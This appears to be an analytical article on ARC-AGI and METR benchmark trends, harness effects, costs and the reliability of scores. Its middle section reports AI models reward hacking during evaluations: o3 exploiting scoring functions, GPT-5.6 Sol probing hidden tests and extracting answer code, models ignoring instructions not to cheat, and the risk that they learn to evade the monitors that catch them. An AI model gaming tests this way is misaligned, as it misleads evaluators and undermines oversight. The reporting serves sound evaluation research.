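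ARC Prize denies that perception limits frontier models on ARC-AGI-3. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of one public environment without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University, and infers that the model could make out the grid. The Duke harness weakens this evidence because it lets the model write Python code to search and transform its record of past moves, and that code may have helped it read the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), by contrast, argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. Giving the same model the same environments once as pictures and once as numbers would help settle the matter.

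Limited memory may also lower AI models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the official harness discarded the OpenAI model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. That is a good reason to use the set-up to compare AI models with each other, but a weaker reason to use it to compare them with people, who remember why they made their last move. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results with and without preserved reasoning.

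"Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* in December 2024, adding that o3 still failed at some very easy tasks. Under ARC Prize's definition, AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and solving one collection of tasks can't show that no such tasks remain. After GPT-6 Astra's result, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

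## What does the rise in ARC-AGI scores show?

On every version of ARC-AGI, the best score has risen from almost zero to nearly the maximum. This took more than five years for the first version, a little over one year for the second and, under one testing method, less than six months for the third. The scores are good evidence that frontier models can now solve problems they recently couldn't, but much weaker evidence about the rate of progress.

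In the tables below, "yes" means ARC Prize ran or verified the test. "Listed" means the score appears on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't give costs or test conditions. A dash marks a missing cost.

### ARC-AGI-1: slow years and an expensive jump

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | not stated |
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% | – | competition result |
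| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | not stated |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 53% | – | competition result |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | 75.7% | $26 | yes |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 | yes |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 94.5% | $11.40 | yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | – | listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – | listed |

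Language models gained five percentage points in four years, but contestants' specialized programs did much better. When ARC Prize published the o3 result in December 2024, it noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could solve 81% of the private tasks. The nearly flat scores before o3 therefore reflect the progress of language models better than that of AI as a whole.

At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 at two levels of computing power, sampling 6 answers per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. The preview scored 11.8 percentage points more with 172 times as much computing power, a gain of less than two points for each doubling. ARC Prize's dollar figures for the cost of these runs are estimates at retail prices, and it has revised them twice. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The o3 it later released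 was a different model, which solved 53% of tasks at its medium setting.

The test can no longer separate the best models. Ten entries in *Results*, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all score 98.5%. They are unlikely to be equally capable, so the last task or two are probably ambiguous or faulty.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95%

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
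| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | – | yes |
| 2025 | Competition winner | 24% (private set) | $0.20 | competition result |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54.0% | $30.57 | yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 | yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% (public set) | under $8 | no |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 | yes |
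| February 2026 | A Gemini model from Google | 84.6% | – | yes |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – | listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – | OpenAI's own figure, also listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | listed |

These are publication dates, which can lag behind the work. Land, an independent researcher, submitted his system in mid-December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result seven weeks later. Google's 84.6% came out about nine days after that, so a slightly longer delay would have kept Land's system from ever holding the record.

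### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to two different records

| Date | System | Harness | Score | Cost per environment | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | – | yes |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% | – | yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | over $180 | yes |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | about $360 | yes |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | – | yes |
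| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $475 | yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $342 | yes |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 97.46% | – | listed |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | not stated | 99.09% | – | listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.00% | – | listed |

The costs are ARC Prize's totals divided by the 55 semi-private environments. Opus 4.6 led the first ranking, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The 0.50% shown for it is its score after ARC Prize revised its scoring. Conditions changed slightly even within the Standard rows. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8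 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

In July the record rose twice in about two weeks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified frontier model to finish a whole game, in a test that cost close to $20,000. Then Opus 5 nearly quadrupled Sol's score. The score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) may understate what the model could do, because ARC Prize had time to run it only at its High setting.

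The scores since October look like saturation, but they can't be used to extend the series of Standard harness scores. *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its score on the Provider Adapter harness, so the page evidently includes scores from other harnesses. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% and Astra 62.7%, but either model could therefore score higher than the other under equal conditions.

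### How the systems find a rule

Four techniques account for most of the progress on the grid puzzles, and the strongest systems combine several of them.

In test-time training, the system makes a temporary copy of a model for each puzzle, trains it briefly on the puzzle's examples, uses it to answer and then discards it. Because three or so examples are very little to train on, developers often add rotated or recoloured versions of them. But in a puzzle where objects fall, a rotated example trains the model to move them the wrong way.

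The 2020 contestants searched for programs by brute force. A language model can now generate likely programs, so the computer has far fewer to try.

In long reasoning, a model writes thousands of words of intermediate steps before it answers. Chollet guessed in December 2024 that o3 was using these steps to do a kind of program search, with each chain of reasoning serving as a program in ordinary language. He pointed out that nobody can run such a program on the examples to see whether it works, so another model has to judge it, and that model can be wrong.

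Loops that propose, check and revise avoid this problem by using real code. ARC Prize subtitled its review of 2025 "Year of the Refinement Loop". The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) explains that the software of Poetiq, an AI start-up, has a language model write a program for the puzzle, runs the program, checks the output and has the model fix the errors. The software then combines several independent runs. A program can still pass the check by reproducing all three examples and yet use the wrong rule.

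### One system, step by step

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system designed not to revise its answers. It uses the commercial models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

First, it collects up to 29 independent answers to a puzzle. For eight, a model reads the grids as text; for ten, a model looks at a picture of the grids; and for eleven, a model writes a program. Land distorted the pictures slightly because models given perfect ones seemed to fall back on reading cell by cell. The prompts contain hardly any advice on how to think. When Land tried detailed instructions, the system did worse on hard puzzles, apparently because every attempt then took the same approach.

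If the first eight answers largely agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise it collects the rest and puts all of them, with the reasoning behind each, into one long prompt. Three copies of GPT-5.2 separately receive this prompt, and each picks a first and a second choice. First choices earn two points and second choices earn one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's two permitted attempts.

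The judges matter because the most popular answer is often wrong on hard puzzles. In one case, 12 candidates gave one wrong grid, 8 gave another, and only one candidate was right. The judges found that the examples didn't show how to treat a pattern at the edge of the grid, and used their two attempts to cover both possibilities.

On the public set, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Taking the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges gained seven of the other eight by choosing a less popular candidate, and a judge gained one by assembling a correct grid from several flawed answers. At least one candidate was right for another 17 grids, so better judging alone could have solved those too. These figures come from a single run, and Land had tuned the system on the same public puzzles. The official result on hidden puzzles was about three points lower, partly because OpenAI's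 privacy mode prevented the models from testing their code as they wrote it.

### Model, harness or money

The record ARC-AGI score can rise because the model is better, the harness is better, or someone paid for more computing. The clearest evidence of how much each contributes comes from pairs of tests in which only one of them changed much.

Extra spending raises scores, but with diminishing returns. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting by one step increased its ARC-AGI-2 score from 43.3% to 52.9% and its cost by 37%. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much and reached only 54.2%. Land's system reached 72.9% at about twenty times the cost of plain GPT-5.2, so its design must have contributed a good deal beyond the effect of extra spending. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers also inflated the system's official cost. On the public set, the system cost $19.69 per task.

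Better models soon surpassed the score achieved with that harness. Land concluded that combining several kinds of reasoning was more effective than scaling any single model, though he expected the advantage to shrink. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was at 92.5%. Within one company's models, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 37.6% for Opus 4.5 to 90.4% for Opus 5, released eight months later. Some of the improvement in models may come from training on similar puzzles.

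The cost of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task, and fourteen months later Land's system scored 94.5% at $11.40, a four-hundredth of the price. Most of that drop reflects how wasteful the first run was, since o3's cheaper setting had already scored 75.7% at $26. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software scored 54.0% at $30.57 per task, while GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 in the same month. Since costs can differ sixteenfold within a month, pairs of results like these are a poor basis for calculating an annual rate.

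ARC-AGI-3 has no comparable series. Between June and September, the total cost of a record run rose from just over $10,000, which ARC Prize called its testing limit, to about $26,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model's token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden environments. The difference lies in what the model could remember between moves.

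On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Whatever it worked out but didn't write down is gone by the next move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it also uses compaction, which replaces older material with a condensed version. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

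| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

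With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. One environment is worth 1.8 points, and the scores in the adapter column differ by less than two environments' worth, so there is no reason to think that "high" is really better than "max". TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

In the Standard results, more reasoning effort generally raises the score and lowers the cost, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, while one that doesn't keeps making moves, and adding to the cost, until ARC Prize stops it. But the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness kept. ARC Prize gives no margin of error, so the difference could also be partly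 noise.

An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public environments with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations as well as its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

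The adapter behind Astra's higher score changes what the model remembers rather than how the task is worded, and OpenAI uses the adapter's two features in ChatGPT and its coding product. Some critics' description of the score as a product of tuning therefore doesn't fit the adapter very well, nor do the warnings reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization". PRO-LONG, a third harness that ARC Prize tried, gives much more help. It let Astra run its own code, and for one maze game the model wrote a path-finder, a combat solver and a program for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

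ARC Prize compares models on the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Adapters differ between companies, so scores obtained with them reflect both the model and the company's memory software. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that company-specific settings create "a potential parity issue", but doesn't mind as long as testers report settings and costs clearly.

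But the same interface doesn't suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness may hold them back more than it holds back models trained differently. The 99.9% score is more relevant for someone who wants to know what customers can get out of Astra.

The most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, showed a 92-point gain but mixed the two harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from the one with retained reasoning and compaction. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher. When both used retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored about 62 points higher, 99.9% against 38.3%, which probably understates the gain because Sol was tested on the easier public environments. On either harness, Astra was a large improvement over Sol, which was released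 two months earlier.

### Why steady progress can look like a leap

A gain of 55 points in two months still isn't a rate of progress in the underlying ability. ARC-AGI gives no credit for being nearly right, so it works like a threshold. Land found that many of the puzzles his system could not solve required long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose a puzzle takes 10 steps, a model has to get all of them right, and its chance of an error at each step halves from one generation to the next. The right-hand column shows a harder version of the test, with 30 steps:

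| Generation | Error rate per step | Score, 10 steps | Score, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% | 47% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 88% | 69% |

The improvement is perfectly regular, but someone watching only the harder test would see almost no progress for two generations and then a surge. If the designers released that test in generation 2 because the older one was becoming too easy, the score would also fall from 11% to 0.1% at the switch.

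ARC-AGI-3 seems to behave like this. ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that has worked out a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to finish games but use many more moves than people. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In May, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often saw correctly what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. With this partial understanding, they scored less than 0.5%.

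The scores in *Results* are also clustered at the extremes. Of the 19 entries with an ARC-AGI-3 score, ten are at about 10% or below, six are above 96%, and three are in between. Mixing harnesses exaggerates the gap, since Astra would be in the middle with its Standard score. But a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 in October and scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can score high on one version and very low on the next.

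The models may still have made a real leap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. ARC Prize also calls Astra a "step-function change". It has watched the replays, so its opinion deserves some weight. But the scores alone would look much the same if the models had improved at a constant rate and happened to cross the threshold in the summer of 2026.

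How much GPT-6 improves on GPT-5.6 depends on the version of ARC-AGI. The score rose by 1 point on ARC-AGI-1, by 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 55 points on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. The gains also differ when the percentages are converted to odds, which grew 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold on the first two versions and about 20-fold on the third, though the last figure is only rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't success rates. The versions have no common scale, and the data don't show which of them is the right measure of how much better GPT-6 is.

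### How long each version lasted

Researchers can avoid comparing scores across versions by comparing how long each version took to fall. Taking the first published score above 80% as the finishing line gives the following:

| Version | Released | First score above 80% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 (87.5%) | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 (84.6%) | 11 months |
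| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 (99.9%) | under 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | March 2026 | none confirmed | – |

People's advantage over the best AI models on ARC-AGI has disappeared sooner each time, and the change is too large to dismiss. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI arrives when nobody can find such an advantage any more.

However, these times have serious weaknesses as a measure of speed. There are only three, and the third depends on the harness. They also depend on which score counts as finishing. ARC Prize's competition set its grand prize at 85%, just above Google's 84.6%. Using that threshold could extend ARC-AGI-2's time by up to four months, to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

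Models also had a head start on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 preview had solved more than three quarters of the older puzzles before ARC-AGI-2 appeared, whereas language models in 2019 were nowhere near solving grid puzzles. People also put more effort into the benchmark later, as it drew more than a thousand teams only with the $1 million competition, nearly five years after the first version. Both the head start and the added effort would shorten the times for later versions even if the models' abilities had grown at a constant rate.

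How long a benchmark lasts depends most on its designers' choices. ARC-AGI-3 might have lasted another year if ARC Prize had made its environments somewhat harder, or Opus 5 might have finished them in July if they had been easier. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. A person couldn't show that such a test is easy for people by playing through it in 20 minutes, so its lifespan would be hard to compare with those of the other three benchmarks.

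## How can a score rise without the capability it is meant to measure?

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability in four ways. A model can exploit the scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking). A company can publish only its best results. Test tasks, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data (contamination). Developers can also train a model on new tasks that closely resemble the test. These make the trend wrong only if they inflate newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

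### How METR catches cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Models probably learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on practice tasks, including exploits. According to NIST, the US standards agency, evaluators increasingly have to look for loopholes in their own tasks as companies rely more on this kind of training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with built-in shortcuts and found that reinforcement learning was associated with more exploits on identical tasks. Newer models are therefore more likely to cheat, so reward hacking can distort the trend in scores as well as the scores themselves.

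METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST tasks (0.7%), but in 39 of 128 runs on the RE-Bench research problems (30%). On one RE-Bench problem, it did so in all 21 runs. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. If so, the rate depends heavily on how a task is built, so a single rate for a model is not very informative.

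METR used two methods to find runs in which a model cheated. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with implausibly high scores, then read every run on the tasks where they had found cheating. HCAST scores have a fixed maximum, so a successful cheat scores no higher than a legitimate success. METR therefore had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the HCAST runs and report suspicious ones. Both methods raise many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. Under METR's standard rule, a run with a confirmed cheating attempt counts as a failure.

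To see how much it was missing, METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitoring model found four cases of cheating, and the inspection of high scores found three, two of which the monitor also found. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, the likely total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. The true number may well be higher, since both methods are good at finding blatant cheating and bad at finding subtle cheating. With so few cases, this is only a rough indication, but METR agrees that its published rates may be far too low.

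Reviewers also have to decide what counts as reward hacking. In many runs, o3 tried to read answers from the task, and METR counted this as reward hacking even though no answers were stored there. METR left another problem out of its totals because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking a rule on purpose or had forgotten it.

Asking models not to cheat hardly helps. When METR added such instructions to one RE-Bench problem and ran o3 20 times with each wording, the model still planned to cheat in most runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research nonprofit, reports that models sometimes ignore these instructions even when they mention them in their reasoning.

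METR's staff remove the cheating they recognize during reviews, so only undetected cheating lengthens the published horizons. The share of cheating that goes undetected could grow. METR warns that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. The chart would then exaggerate recent growth, and readers could not tell this from the chart alone.

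### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its TH1.1 tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on its simple ReAct harness. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR has not published the rate, but it did publish what happens to the time horizon under three ways of counting these runs:

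| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is over 16 months of progress. No other choice in METR's analysis affects the estimate nearly as much. Leaving out the public tasks or drawing the curve differently changed the 50% horizons in Barry's note by less than one doubling.

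It takes only a few tasks to produce such a gap. Take again the invented model that solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and suppose that of five 16-hour tasks it solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. The same simplified calculation as before gives these horizons:

| The two cheated tasks count as | 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 5 | 10 hours |
| Nothing | 2 of 3 | 57 hours |
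| Successes | 4 of 5 | about 1,800 hours |

A fit to all of METR's tasks would vary less, but TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so how a few of them are scored can determine the result.

METR's usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, is well justified. The human time for a task is the time it takes to do the work honestly, so a cheating run is no evidence that the model can do it. The human testers also had money at stake, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way models do. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, in which case the rule makes its horizon too short. Thaman found that closing loopholes cut exploits by 87.7% without making the models' work less correct, so the models apparently didn't need the exploits on those tasks.

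Dropping the cheating runs can make Sol's time horizon too long, because if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it found hard, the remaining tasks are the ones it found easier. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains why the confidence interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes instead gives Sol credit for finding loopholes, which is a real skill but not the one that METR's human times measure.

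METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it means Sol can't serve as evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to decide how capable Sol was.

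Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who plotted that figure in June might have concluded that progress had stalled, but plotting 270 hours would have shown the biggest jump in the chart's history.

### Choosing which results to publish

Selective reporting can affect METR's chart even though METR does its own testing. The confidentiality agreement for the Sol evaluation gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result and can freely publish anything that depends only on public information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on nonpublic information.

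METR publishes a time horizon for a public model only once it has an estimate it considers reliable. This keeps unreliable estimates off the chart, but the models that are hardest to measure tend to be the newest and most capable, so the most recent part of the trend has the most gaps.

Companies can also choose which result to promote. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the headlines about GPT-6 Astra was the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort. The six averaged 98.3%, so picking the best added 1.6 points, far less than the choice of harness did.

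Picking the best of several results raises a score more on a noisier benchmark. If six settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be nearly 4 points above the average. If companies have always done this to the same extent, the published scores are higher but the trend is still about right. The trend becomes too steep when companies try more settings than they used to, or when only the newer models get a favourable harness, as in the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

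### What hidden tasks prevent

The usual defence against contamination is to keep test tasks secret, as METR and ARC Prize both do. When testing open-source models, METR also uses only hosting services that can run them without retaining data. Without such precautions, contamination would probably distort the trend in scores as well as their level, since newer models train on later copies of the web, which contain more discussion of the tests.

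Comparing public with hidden scores can reveal memorized answers. Two systems have both:

| System | Benchmark | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's system | ARC-AGI-2 | about 76% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% | 7.8% |

Neither gap is good evidence of memorization. Each ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 tasks, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of five or six points from chance alone. Sol's score fell by nearly half on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 environments, but those environments are harder.

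Training on puzzles that resemble the test raises scores on both the public and hidden sets, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't rule out targeted training. ARC Prize matched the ARC-AGI-2 test sets to each other, which also made practice on the public puzzles better preparation for the hidden ones.

In its technical report on the 2025 competition, ARC Prize explains that a model can overfit even a secret test if the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on a lot of public material. ARC Prize believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose.

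ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training to recognize the format. Many people have published ARC puzzles and solutions, so the model could have seen this material without seeing the hidden tasks. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help find a puzzle's rule. The model may have learned more useful things from the same material, such as which kinds of rule are common, but ARC Prize can't say how much this raised the model's score.

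OpenAI openly trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, which would be about 300 puzzles. This broke no rules, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that systems can learn the puzzles' format and the basic concepts behind them. But without a score for the same model before that training, outsiders can't tell how much of the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to the o3 preview's 75.7% came from better reasoning and how much came from training on the puzzles.

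Developers can also generate as many practice puzzles as they like. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. It built on the previous year's winning system, which came from another team, the ARChitects. The ARChitects' new entry came second with 17%. The synthetic data may explain much of NVARC's lead, though the two systems also differed in other ways. This kind of training distorts the trend when developers do more of it from one year to the next, which seems likely once a benchmark becomes famous.

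### Does training for the test count as progress?

Models, like people, get better at debugging by practising it. If a company trains its models on thousands of programming tasks like METR's, they will probably become more useful to programmers, and their longer time horizons will reflect a real improvement. ARC Prize complains about overfitting, but it also considers today's reasoning models a real advance because they can adapt to tasks that are fairly different from anything in their training data.

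A benchmark is meant to measure more than performance on its own tasks. Suppose a vocabulary test asks about 50 words from a dictionary of 20,000. A student who knows half the dictionary gets about 25 right. If she then memorizes the 25 she missed, she gets all 50, as if she knew the whole dictionary, but she has learned only 25 more words. This problem is called contamination, and a new set of questions would expose it.

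Now suppose the examiners take all their questions from a published list of 2,000 words, and she learns the 1,000 that she didn't know. She gets full marks on every version of the test, including hidden ones. She has made real progress, but she knows 11,000 words, not the 20,000 her score implies. The score is right if her job only requires the words on the list, but badly misleading if it requires the whole dictionary.

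Both sides have a point, and whose point matters more depends on the benchmark. METR's tasks resemble paid work, so training on similar tasks has some value even if the skill doesn't transfer further. Filling in ARC-AGI's coloured grids has no practical use, so its scores matter only as a sign of a broader ability to learn, and targeted training reduces their value more.

A score can be free of contamination and still be weak evidence of broader ability. CompressARC, which won a prize in 2025, is a tiny neural network that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. According to ARC Prize, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. That is four times GPT-4o's score, although the two may not have been tested on the same puzzles. CompressARC's score can't come from memorized answers, but it has none of GPT-4o's other abilities.

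Tasks written after a model's training has ended are the best check on memorization, but they have to be as hard as the old ones. o3 scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from practice. Training on similar tasks is more difficult to detect than memorization, because the practice also helps with new tasks that closely resemble the old ones, and nobody can be sure that very different tasks are equally hard or require the same ability.

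*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from Weco AI, compares an agent's scores on two sets of software tests. The agent builds a program from a written specification and can check its work against visible tests, each covering a single feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests try three commands one at a time, and the hidden tests use queries that need all three. A properly built program should pass both sets, so *SpecBench* treats the difference between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. If that difference grew from one generation of models to the next, the visible scores would exaggerate the trend.

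When outsiders rerun a test with their own harness and publish every setting, a company can't choose the most flattering result. But this replication doesn't address contamination or targeted practice, because the outsiders are testing the same trained model. The most direct evidence of what targeted practice does would come from training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing them on ARC-AGI and on unrelated reasoning tasks. If the practice raised only the ARC-AGI score, the model would just have become better at puzzles. For frontier models, only the companies that build them can run this experiment.

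## Do longer time horizons mean AI can do longer real work?

METR's latest tests put the time horizon of the best models at about a working week, but this doesn't mean they can take over a week of someone's job. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it noted that the models available then couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. It added that it was unclear how the models' rapid gains translated into practical impact.

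Time horizons on real work might be shorter than the ones METR measures but grow at the same rate, in which case they would follow METR's chart after a delay. If they also grow more slowly, the chart would become a worse guide to real work every year.

### What METR's tasks leave out

| | METR's tasks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program marks the result | People judge the result and may disagree |
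| Other people | None | Colleagues, customers, sometimes rivals |
| Mistakes | Rarely costly | Can lose data, money or a customer |
| Resources | Seldom scarce | Budgets and deadlines matter |
| Surroundings | Change only if the agent changes them | Change while the work is going on |
| Instructions | Complete, with a clear goal | Often vague, and the goal may shift |
| Prior context | Not needed | Can take months to acquire |

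The first five differences come from METR's 2025 paper. Witkin credits METR for listing them but considers the tasks contrived. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that most other AI benchmarks also use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the differences matter. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

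Agents did worse on messy tasks than expected from the tasks' length, by about 8 percentage points for each point of messiness. If that relationship continued beyond METR's tasks, an agent's success rate on a task with 9 points of messiness would be almost 50 percentage points lower than on an average METR task of the same length. An agent that completes the METR task half the time would almost always fail the messier one.

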